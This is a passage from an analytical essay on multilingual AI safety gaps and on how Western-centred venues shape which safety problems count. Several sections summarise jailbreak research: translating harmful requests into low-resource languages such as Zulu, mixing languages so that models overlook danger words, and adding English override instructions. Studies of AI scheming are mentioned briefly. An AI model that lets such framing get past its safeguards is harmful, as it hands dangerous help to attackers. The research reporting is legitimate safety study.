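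Many people also mix languages within a sentence, such as Hindi and English. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) bring together several of their teams' studies of this and related problems. The three work at IIT Kharagpur and TCG CREST in India and at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. They report that when a request mixes languages, the model pays less attention to words that signal danger, such as "violence", and more to the harmless words around them, an effect they call saliency drift.

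Repairs developers make in English may not work in other languages either. Banerjee and colleagues tested methods that change a single fact inside a model without retraining it. A correction made in English often failed to appear when somebody asked in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Translating every request into English before checking it only partly solves this, because translation errors can hide a danger or create a false one, as they did with the Malawian woman's waters.

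### The studies of 2023

Several teams measured the problem within weeks of one another in late 2023, on models now long out of date. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University in the United States used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4, translated its replies back into English, and judged whether it had helped.

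GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn succeeded with 79%. The better-known 79% figure measures what a determined attacker could do with a translation tool. The Zulu figure is a closer guide to what someone who speaks one of these languages would experience.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, came mainly from the Singapore laboratory of DAMO Academy, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages, which they grouped by how much text was available for training. Without any deliberate attack, models produced harmful answers about three times as often in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. When the team added an English instruction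 designed to defeat the safeguards, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in 80.92% of cases and GPT-4 in 40.71%.

A third team, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tested ten widely spoken languages that autumn and also found more unsafe answers in languages other than English. Chinese companies therefore helped to pose this problem from the start, and it is one of the better examples of Chinese influence on the field's questions. No African institution led any of the three studies, although some of the most striking results came from tests in Zulu and Swahili. This pattern fits Hountondji's idea of extraversion.

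### From translated attacks to local harms

Indian researchers have since extended this work beyond translation. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when rephrased in a mixture of languages. In some cases with Arabic and Hindi, the rate exceeded 90%. Their remedy detects when the model's attention drifts from the dangerous words ("saliency drift") and restores it, which recovered about 80% of the lost safety. If that recovery applies to the average rate, roughly 21% of attacks would still succeed, more than twice the English rate.

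Mixed language at least partly meets the test for a new problem, because a developer could make a model equally safe in pure Hindi and pure English and still leave this weakness open. By contrast, XThreatBench, one of the team's benchmarks, is close to the work of 2023. Banerjee and colleagues describe 3,150 translated prompts in the same ten languages the Alibaba team used, ten times that team's 315 requests.

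Their work on cultural harm counts culturally insensitive answers as safety failures. The team wrote test questions about 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures still gave answers that local annotators found insensitive or harmful. Many of these answers would have passed a translated English benchmark. Training on the preferences of people from each culture reduced the harm, often without making answers less informative.

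Annotators can also be wrong or prejudiced, and a fair account of a persecuted minority might offend most people in a country. Local judgement is good evidence of what local people find harmful, but it does not settle what a model ought to say. A developer who uses it has to decide which local people to ask and how to handle their disagreements.

In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise with participants from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 50 experts took part in person and about 300 people online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and in their own languages, and specialists from the participating countries helped define what counted as bias in their countries.

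The organisers published the results in February 2025. More than two-thirds of the successful attempts were in regional languages, but that share depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it is not a failure rate. The method matters more than the percentage because participants could report harms that nobody in California had thought to list. This let them change the definition of failure as well as translate it.

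Singapore's AI safety institute then led a more standardised exercise with counterparts from countries including Japan, Britain, France and Kenya. They tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The results, published in 2025 and in a longer paper in 2026, showed that safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. Automated judges were also less reliable in some languages than others. The five categories of harm, which included privacy and violent crime, were the same in every language. The testers concluded that translations needed to take more account of local culture.

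The jailbreak studies of 2023 came from Brown, Alibaba and Tencent and were about translation from the beginning, so the field did not take a broad problem from the Global South and narrow it to translation. African and Indian specialists brought a broader concern about language, which includes whether people can use a system at all. The Abu Dhabi group, for instance, wants to judge language access by whether users complete their task, and asks whether developers could build systems from speech alone for people who do not read.

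The narrow version has spread faster because it is easy to standardise. At the Delhi summit, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks for performance in many languages, according to Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's AI programme. Neither commitment requires a company to let anyone in Malawi redefine harm. The UN secretary-general hopes that safety will travel with the technology once countries test it in the same way. Orembo (2026) makes a similar objection to this hope in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, arguing that it assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

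Starting with translation is still reasonable. It finds real failures and lets several countries compare their scores, and a company can hardly dispute that bomb-making instructions are as dangerous in Zulu as in English. Local definitions cost more and make results harder to compare. Chair said that Africa has over 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was building good datasets for only 50. Even the translated exercise would need 200 rounds of ten languages to cover them all.

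Some African systems will also need testing. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* includes ways to red-team systems trained on the continent, along with small tools for detecting disinformation in African languages. A local developer may know more about local harms than a foreign one, but has the same reasons to overlook faults in its own product.

### What governments ranked first

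The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 submissions. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The ranking groups governments from every continent together, so it does not show what the African or Latin American ones chose. It also does not show how citizens would vote, since the submissions came from organisations and people who chose to write. More than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and civil society sent the largest share. The ranking therefore can't support the conclusion that governments in poor countries want computers while their citizens want protection.

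The question's format may exaggerate the difference. The question, which the OECD (2026) reproduces in its own submission, asked respondents to select up to four of seven themes but not to rank them. Suppose that 100 governments replied, all of them chose capacity-building and 95 also chose safety. If the UN ranked the themes by how many respondents chose each, capacity-building would come first, although 95 governments thought both were urgent.

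The theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was broad enough that a researcher worried about extinction and a charity worried about welfare algorithms could both choose it. Someone concerned about AI giving unsafe answers in Swahili might have chosen it or the separate theme that included cultural and linguistic effects. Respondents could therefore rank safety highly without accepting the field's usual list of problems.

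Several submissions from civil society ask for capacity and safety together. The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asked for funding for multilingual tests, local benchmarks and independent audits, led by institutions in developing countries. Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026) says the alliance also wanted red lines for developing and using AI. A government that builds a laboratory to test welfare software increases both its capacity and its safety.

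*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that the alliance and another coalition called for "a South-led AI paradigm". The Tech Global Institute asked the UN not to treat policies from Africa, Asia and Latin America as secondary adaptations of European or American ones, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* goes further and sets out a plan to reorient the AI economy towards meaningful work and a healthy planet. The capability to build and govern AI, which the South Centre calls for, would not satisfy all of these groups.

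The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of converging views that the co-chairs named after the dialogue: weighing AI's opportunities against its risks, closing gaps in capacity, protecting human rights and especially children, and cooperating internationally. Safety was not a separate area, although most groups had ranked it first.

The consultation is a reason for caution about claims of what "the Global South" wants from AI safety. A minister who puts capacity first and a campaigner who puts safety first may come from the same city, and each can truthfully claim support there. In Delhi, Thigo said "I speak for Africa" while also pointing out that Africa is 54 countries. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* describes Africa's opportunities and challenges as different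 from those elsewhere, and the Observatory consulted experts and institutions before saying so. That is a better basis for a regional claim than one person's nationality, but AI experts are not typical of the population in any country.

A spokesperson can misjudge even the speakers of a single language. Chair observed that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very different forms of what outsiders call Kiswahili, so one Kenyan translator cannot settle how a chatbot should talk to Kenyans. The Abu Dhabi contributors also warn that research with communities tends to reach the people who are easiest to find, and often the better off. A spokesperson can at least say whom they asked, who disagreed, and which of those people would have to live with the system.

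## Whether English-language venues keep other framings at the margin

When Philip Thigo said in Delhi that a handful of institutions should not define which risks people measure, he took for granted that a handful of institutions do. Many critics of AI safety think so too. Their full charge runs as follows:

1. A few venues decide which safety problems count.
2. People in the United States and Britain control those venues.
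3. The venues filter out other framings for reasons unrelated to merit.
4. The field is worse for it.

A venue here means anywhere researchers publish, train, meet or apply for funding. The charge that English-language venues keep other framings at the margin fits some of them much better than others.

### How the field built its own venues

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Alignment researchers therefore built their own places to train, publish and find funding.

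*Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, examines four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A typical member might join a student society, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers on a forum. Funding sped this up, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many of the community's projects for less than a year before going bankrupt. Members then took the same ideas into companies, universities and government.

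According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the AI safety community influence but also put it at risk of becoming an intellectual monoculture. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their data and other materials and disclose red-teaming results, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. The code would help outsiders who think a result is wrong more than those who think the researchers asked the wrong question.

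The ethnography explains well how members come to share a list of problems. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in any depth, so they can't say whether a group formed in Beijing or Nairobi would have been less uniform.

### Who gets in, and who pays

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a public web forum. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only after they have gained "significant trust" from existing members. The moderators suggest earning that trust by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor in Shanghai with twenty conference papers on alignment would therefore still have to earn the members' trust.

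Grants and fellowships also come from a small group of funders. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Donors with similar views pay for much of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

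*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs newcomers to the same names. It recommends MATS and a similar programme, and lists four funders: Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and the British government's AI Security Institute. None of the four is based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. It also links to a repository of open problems and encourages readers to pick one, so recruits start on problems that somebody else has posed.

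The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a venue for governments, had ten members at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Four were non-Western, but only Kenya was in the Global South, and neither China nor India belonged. Scientific strength can't explain this selection, because China had several laboratories capable of testing frontier models and Kenya had none.

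For forums, fellowships and funders, the first two premises are largely right. Transformer describes the field as highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and funders have changed what people study. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, "misguided", and blames it on the enthusiasm of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and a co-author gave a similar explanation: students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

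But Saphra and Hendrycks both work in the United States, and so do many of the people who find this community closed. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent its methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences, one common answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, said people he already knew were much easier to assess than strangers.

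If grantmakers prefer people they know, the effect can be nearly the same as if they preferred Americans. A doctoral student in Berkeley is much more likely than one in Kampala to meet a grantmaker at a party.

### What conferences select

The big machine-learning conferences work differently. Authors submit papers anonymously to NeurIPS, one of the largest, without needing anyone's trust. People without an institutional email address, in any country, may wait up to two weeks for an account on the submission site.

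Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's sample of ten conferences, 97.1% appeared at the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Those seven also published 97.5% of all papers in the sample, so their share of safety papers is almost exactly proportional to their size. Safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the papers at the three ethics conferences (63 of 1,708, or 3.7%) than at the other seven (3.1%).

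The kinds of evidence in the papers are more revealing:

| Evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Testing whether a chatbot helps pregnant women in Malawi reach a clinic in time requires studying pregnant women in Malawi. A team that did so would find very few safety papers to use as a model, and its reviewers would probably never have written one. Silva's figures can't show whether the conferences reject such papers or seldom receive them, because the sample contains only accepted work. The sample also covers only the main tracks, and NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, where an argument for a different list of problems would fit better.

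The conferences' priorities also differed from those of the forums. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with scheming by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of systems that may be misaligned. Researchers publish much of their work on those subjects elsewhere, often through companies, non-profits and government institutes. This counts against the first premise, at least for conferences, because people worried about catastrophe gained the attention of governments without first dominating the programme at NeurIPS.

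The second premise also fails for conference authorship. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,046 authors from China, 9,058 from the United States and 1,044 from Britain. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) likewise found that China had become the largest contributor.

A foundation in California runs NeurIPS, and its programme chairs for 2026 all work at Western institutions. The senior programme chair is at Harvard, and the four programme chairs are at the University of Michigan, McGill University, Berkeley and Google DeepMind. Other senior posts are more widely spread, with one general chair at National Taiwan University, a tutorial chair at Peking University, and a chair of the evaluations and datasets track at Ant Group. The last of these posts may matter most to safety research, which relies heavily on benchmarks.

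Chinese institutions are also less well represented among the papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, another leading conference, an honour given to only 4% of papers. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), they accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on posters in 2026 but 30% on oral presentations, while American institutions accounted for about 30% on posters and 40% on oral presentations. Selectors may prefer American papers, or the American papers may be better. Anonymous review makes prejudice against Chinese names less likely, though reviewers can sometimes identify authors from a version already online. But it doesn't hide an unfamiliar framing, which reviewers can see in the paper itself.

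### The cost of writing in English

Language is the barrier with the best measurements. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries, including Bolivia, Britain, Japan and Nigeria. *Science over language*, a plea to publishers, gives the main results for scientists from countries with low proficiency in English, compared with native speakers:

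- They took nearly twice as long to read an article in English.
- They took 51% longer to write one.
- Journals were 12.5 times as likely to ask them to improve their English during revision.
- They were 2.6 times as likely to have a paper rejected because of its language.

If a native speaker writes three papers in 90 days, somebody who needs 51% longer finishes two in the same time. The 51% figure comes from scientists' own estimates, in a field where people publish in journals, and China was not among the eight countries surveyed. Language models can now correct a paper's English in minutes, so writing probably takes less time than it did when the survey was done.

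Poor English probably hurts a paper that tries to restate a problem more than one that tries to solve it. A team with a new defence against jailbreaks can put its main result in a table that any reviewer understands. A team that thinks the table measures the wrong thing has to persuade the reviewer in prose and anticipate objections from people who have never lived where the problem arises. If poor English hurt every paper equally, China and Nigeria would have fewer publications, but no framing would be favoured over another. No study has tested whether this difference exists in AI safety.

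### Whether others overlook Chinese work

People often accuse Chinese scientists of citing one another too much, but raw citation shares can mislead because they don't account for how much each country publishes. Suppose China publishes 30% of a field's papers and Chinese authors give 39% of their citations to Chinese work, while Denmark publishes 1% and Danish authors give 4% of theirs to Danish work. The Danes then cite their compatriots at four times the rate expected by chance, and the Chinese at only 1.3 times.

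*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) corrects for this by comparing actual citations with a randomly reshuffled network. Researchers in every country cite domestic work more than they would by chance. China's home bias is no stronger than that of other major research producers, and it has been falling. Some of the remaining preference for domestic work may not be bias, since a country's researchers may cite one another as the experts on a subject.

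Even if American and Chinese researchers equally favor papers from their own countries, the effects can differ. American researchers who read mostly American papers will keep encountering the formulations that Americans wrote in 2016, and can miss a newer one from Shanghai without having a low opinion of Chinese work. Chinese researchers with the same habit would encounter Chinese formulations, but many of those start from the American ones.

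Evidence of personal discrimination is mixed. Cook (2026), in *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, compared faculty in the top 100 American departments of sociology, economics, chemistry and physics. Chinese men needed more citations than non-Chinese men to get a tenure-track job of the same prestige, but Chinese women needed fewer than non-Chinese women. General prejudice against Chinese scientists would not by itself explain this pattern, and the study did not cover computer science.

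### Sanctions, visas and a boycott

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations, implying that the conference would refuse papers from companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some people outside China also protested, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers.

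The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott of NeurIPS on 27 March. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that CAST had stopped taking applications for money to attend the conference and that its funding programmes would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research output. NeurIPS withdrew the rule later that day. Baptista wrote for Reuters that the restriction would again apply only to a narrower list that the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers.

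The American rule lasted four days, but CAST did not lift its own penalty afterward. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers in 2026 because they feared that officials would consider it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

The affair was not just a clerical error, though, because US officials can overrule even welcoming editors and conference chairs. NeurIPS still operates under American law, and the eligibility section of its current handbook only refers authors to US State Department guidelines. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a precedent from 2004, when the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask for permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and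 Cuba.

Visa requirements also keep people away, even when there is no such dispute. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas were so hard to get. The 2026 conference meets in Sydney, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris, which helps some people, but a Nigerian citizen needs a visa for all three.

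NeurIPS does try to widen access. In its October newsletter, it announced six grants, chosen from 134 applications, for projects that bring more people into AI research, as well as events for under-represented groups. These measures address barriers to who can take part, and visa and sanctions rules are barriers of the same kind. A sanctions rule would exclude a Huawei paper on jailbreaks as well as a Huawei paper arguing that jailbreaks are the wrong problem. Such rules are unrelated to merit, as the third premise requires, but they do not single out unfamiliar framings.

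The clearest report of research being filtered by content comes from inside OpenAI, an American company. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances. Researchers there, who were already at the centre of the field, sometimes never began a project because they expected a refusal. This is one anonymous account, but it matches critics' suspicion that people throughout the field drop questions before anyone has judged their merits.

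### Who writes about bias

Ideas of fair treatment vary between societies, so research on AI bias is a good place to look for excluded framings. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 publications from the main scientific databases. The lead authors work at a research centre in Nepal. The study counted papers by the first author's country to distinguish leading research from taking part in it.

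American first authors wrote 48.7% of the papers, compared with 7.4% for China, 6.8% for Britain and 2.9% for India. The concentration was greatest in general work on fairness, where researchers develop the definitions and methods that others then apply to medicine, recommendations or chatbots. Americans were first authors of 58.3% of those papers, and Chinese researchers of 1.3%. In work on bias in language models, the Chinese share was 17.2%.

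Shrestha and colleagues worry that a definition from a few rich countries will fail elsewhere. They point out that many Westerners see direct eye contact as a sign of confidence, while in Japan it can seem disrespectful. A hiring system that rewarded eye contact could meet an American standard and still treat Japanese applicants badly.

The gap between 1.3% and 17.2% is hard to explain by exclusion. Chinese researchers publish many papers at English-language conferences, including on bias, so reviewers would have to reject their general papers on fairness while accepting their papers on language models. More likely, Chinese researchers write few general papers. They may find the subject less interesting or less useful to their careers, or avoid it because discrimination can be politically sensitive. Exclusion is a more plausible explanation for India's low share, but lack of money would also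 explain it.

Counts like this can also miss work published only in other languages, as ETO's does. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviewed 1,570 papers, all in English, and found an overwhelming focus on North America and Europe. This fairly describes what an English-speaking researcher would read, which is perhaps what matters for the field's agenda, but it cannot rule out work on fairness by researchers in China or Brazil.

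### Whether the field is worse for it

AI safety has benefited from its insularity in some ways. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had needed the approval of ordinary computer scientists in the 2000s, they might have given up, and few people would now be working on loss of control. Forum posts are also free to read and get detailed replies within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long at the frontier.

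Alignment was itself a marginal framing that mainstream venues ignored, which complicates the charge that English-language venues keep other framings at the margin. Its supporters started their own venues instead of waiting for admission, and researchers in Delhi, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi are now doing much the same. But the early alignment researchers found rich donors who shared their worries, and a group concerned with informal workers or shared telephones may not find such donors.

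The drawbacks are easiest to see where outsiders noticed a problem that the AI safety community had missed. Between 2020 and 2025, several teams found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. Although safety training had caused harm, according to Silva the teams described it in terms of ethics and published it as ethics research. An engineer who reads only safety papers could easily repeat the mistake. This example is entirely American, so including more foreign researchers would not necessarily have prevented it.

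A small community may also believe its own results too readily. Transformer quotes a paper that compares current studies of scheming, the hypothesis that AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to experiments fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that most of the studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect AI to be dangerous. Critics from elsewhere would help only if they were less inclined to expect this, and a researcher in Beijing who learned about scheming from the same forum might be just as inclined.

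The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. The strongest argument for it is that the field has missed particular harms, such as unsafe answers in languages other than English, that people with different experience might have noticed sooner.

### Explanations other than exclusion

Chinese researchers' late entry explains much of why their framings remain at the margin. They published little on advanced AI risk before 2021, by which time the five problems proposed in 2016 had become standard. Citations are also concentrated in a few works. In the sample that Shrestha and colleagues studied, the median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5. Even if every reviewer were fair, an excellent new formulation would have trouble displacing one that hundreds of papers already use.

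Chinese institutions encouraged their own scientists to write what reviewers at English-language conferences would accept. CAST could punish NeurIPS by no longer counting its papers in career evaluations only because they had counted before. Chinese evaluators had helped create the dependence that Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, criticised after the dispute: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." This explanation overlaps with the charge of exclusion, since the incentive works only because foreign venues have so much prestige.

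The Chinese state also sets limits. Chinese researchers have obvious reasons not to define AI safety around censorship or police surveillance, and foreign non-profits cannot easily fund such work. But these limits cannot explain why Chinese framings that the authorities like, such as the 45-degree law or the complaint about chip controls, are also absent.

Many researchers may prefer established problems. Someone studying jailbreaks, whether in China or the United States, has a benchmark, earlier results to beat and a conference interested in the topic. The concentration of safety papers on three subjects suggests that Americans follow this incentive as well.

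Finally, other framings may exist in Chinese-language publications that outsiders do not read. *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) reports that China had more than 4,400 scientific and technical journals in 2001, which published around half a million papers a year. It traced citations around one of them, the chemistry journal *Acta Chimica Sinica*, and concluded that Chinese-language journals remained poorly connected to international science even when the main international index included them. This evidence is old and concerns chemistry, and computer scientists now publish far more in English. Still, a paper can have no influence abroad simply because researchers there cannot read it, even if no venue has rejected it.

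Several of these explanations could be true at once. They make different predictions, however, and researchers could check most of them:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Reviewers give the same paper a lower score when its setting is Kenya instead of Montana, or when only its English is worse |
| Late entry | Chinese and American papers that restate a problem are equally influential at the same age |
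| Career incentives | Researchers choose different problems after their employers stop rewarding conference papers |
| State limits | Chinese researchers take up politically sensitive framings after moving abroad, but change little else |
| Preference for established problems | Researchers with secure jobs and money of their own keep to the usual list, in Chinese as well as in English |
| Unread venues | Chinese-language journals contain restated problems that English papers never cite |

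Alatas's classroom trick could be turned into an experiment to test for exclusion. Reviewers would receive the hypothetical Nairobi team's argument that a chatbot can do harm by refusing medical questions where clinics are far away. Half would see it with Kenyan place names and half with places in rural Montana. If reviewers called the Montana version a general problem and the Kenyan version a local application, merit could not explain the difference. NeurIPS could run such a trial, since according to its handbook the programme chairs already test the review process with randomised experiments.

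A second test could use existing records, because ICLR publishes rejected papers with their reviews. Anyone could look for papers that define a safety problem differently and read why reviewers rejected them. If there are hardly any, the shortage begins before submission. If there are many, and reviewers object mostly to missing benchmarks, the dispute is over whether it is fair to require benchmarks from a paper arguing about what benchmarks should measure.

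CAST's boycott may provide a third. Some Chinese researchers who used to submit to NeurIPS will have sent their 2026 papers to conferences at home. If they choose different safety problems there, the foreign venue had been shaping their questions. If they send the same studies of jailbreaks and reward hacking, the venue probably had not been, although habits from ten years of writing for foreign reviewers could take more than one season to change.
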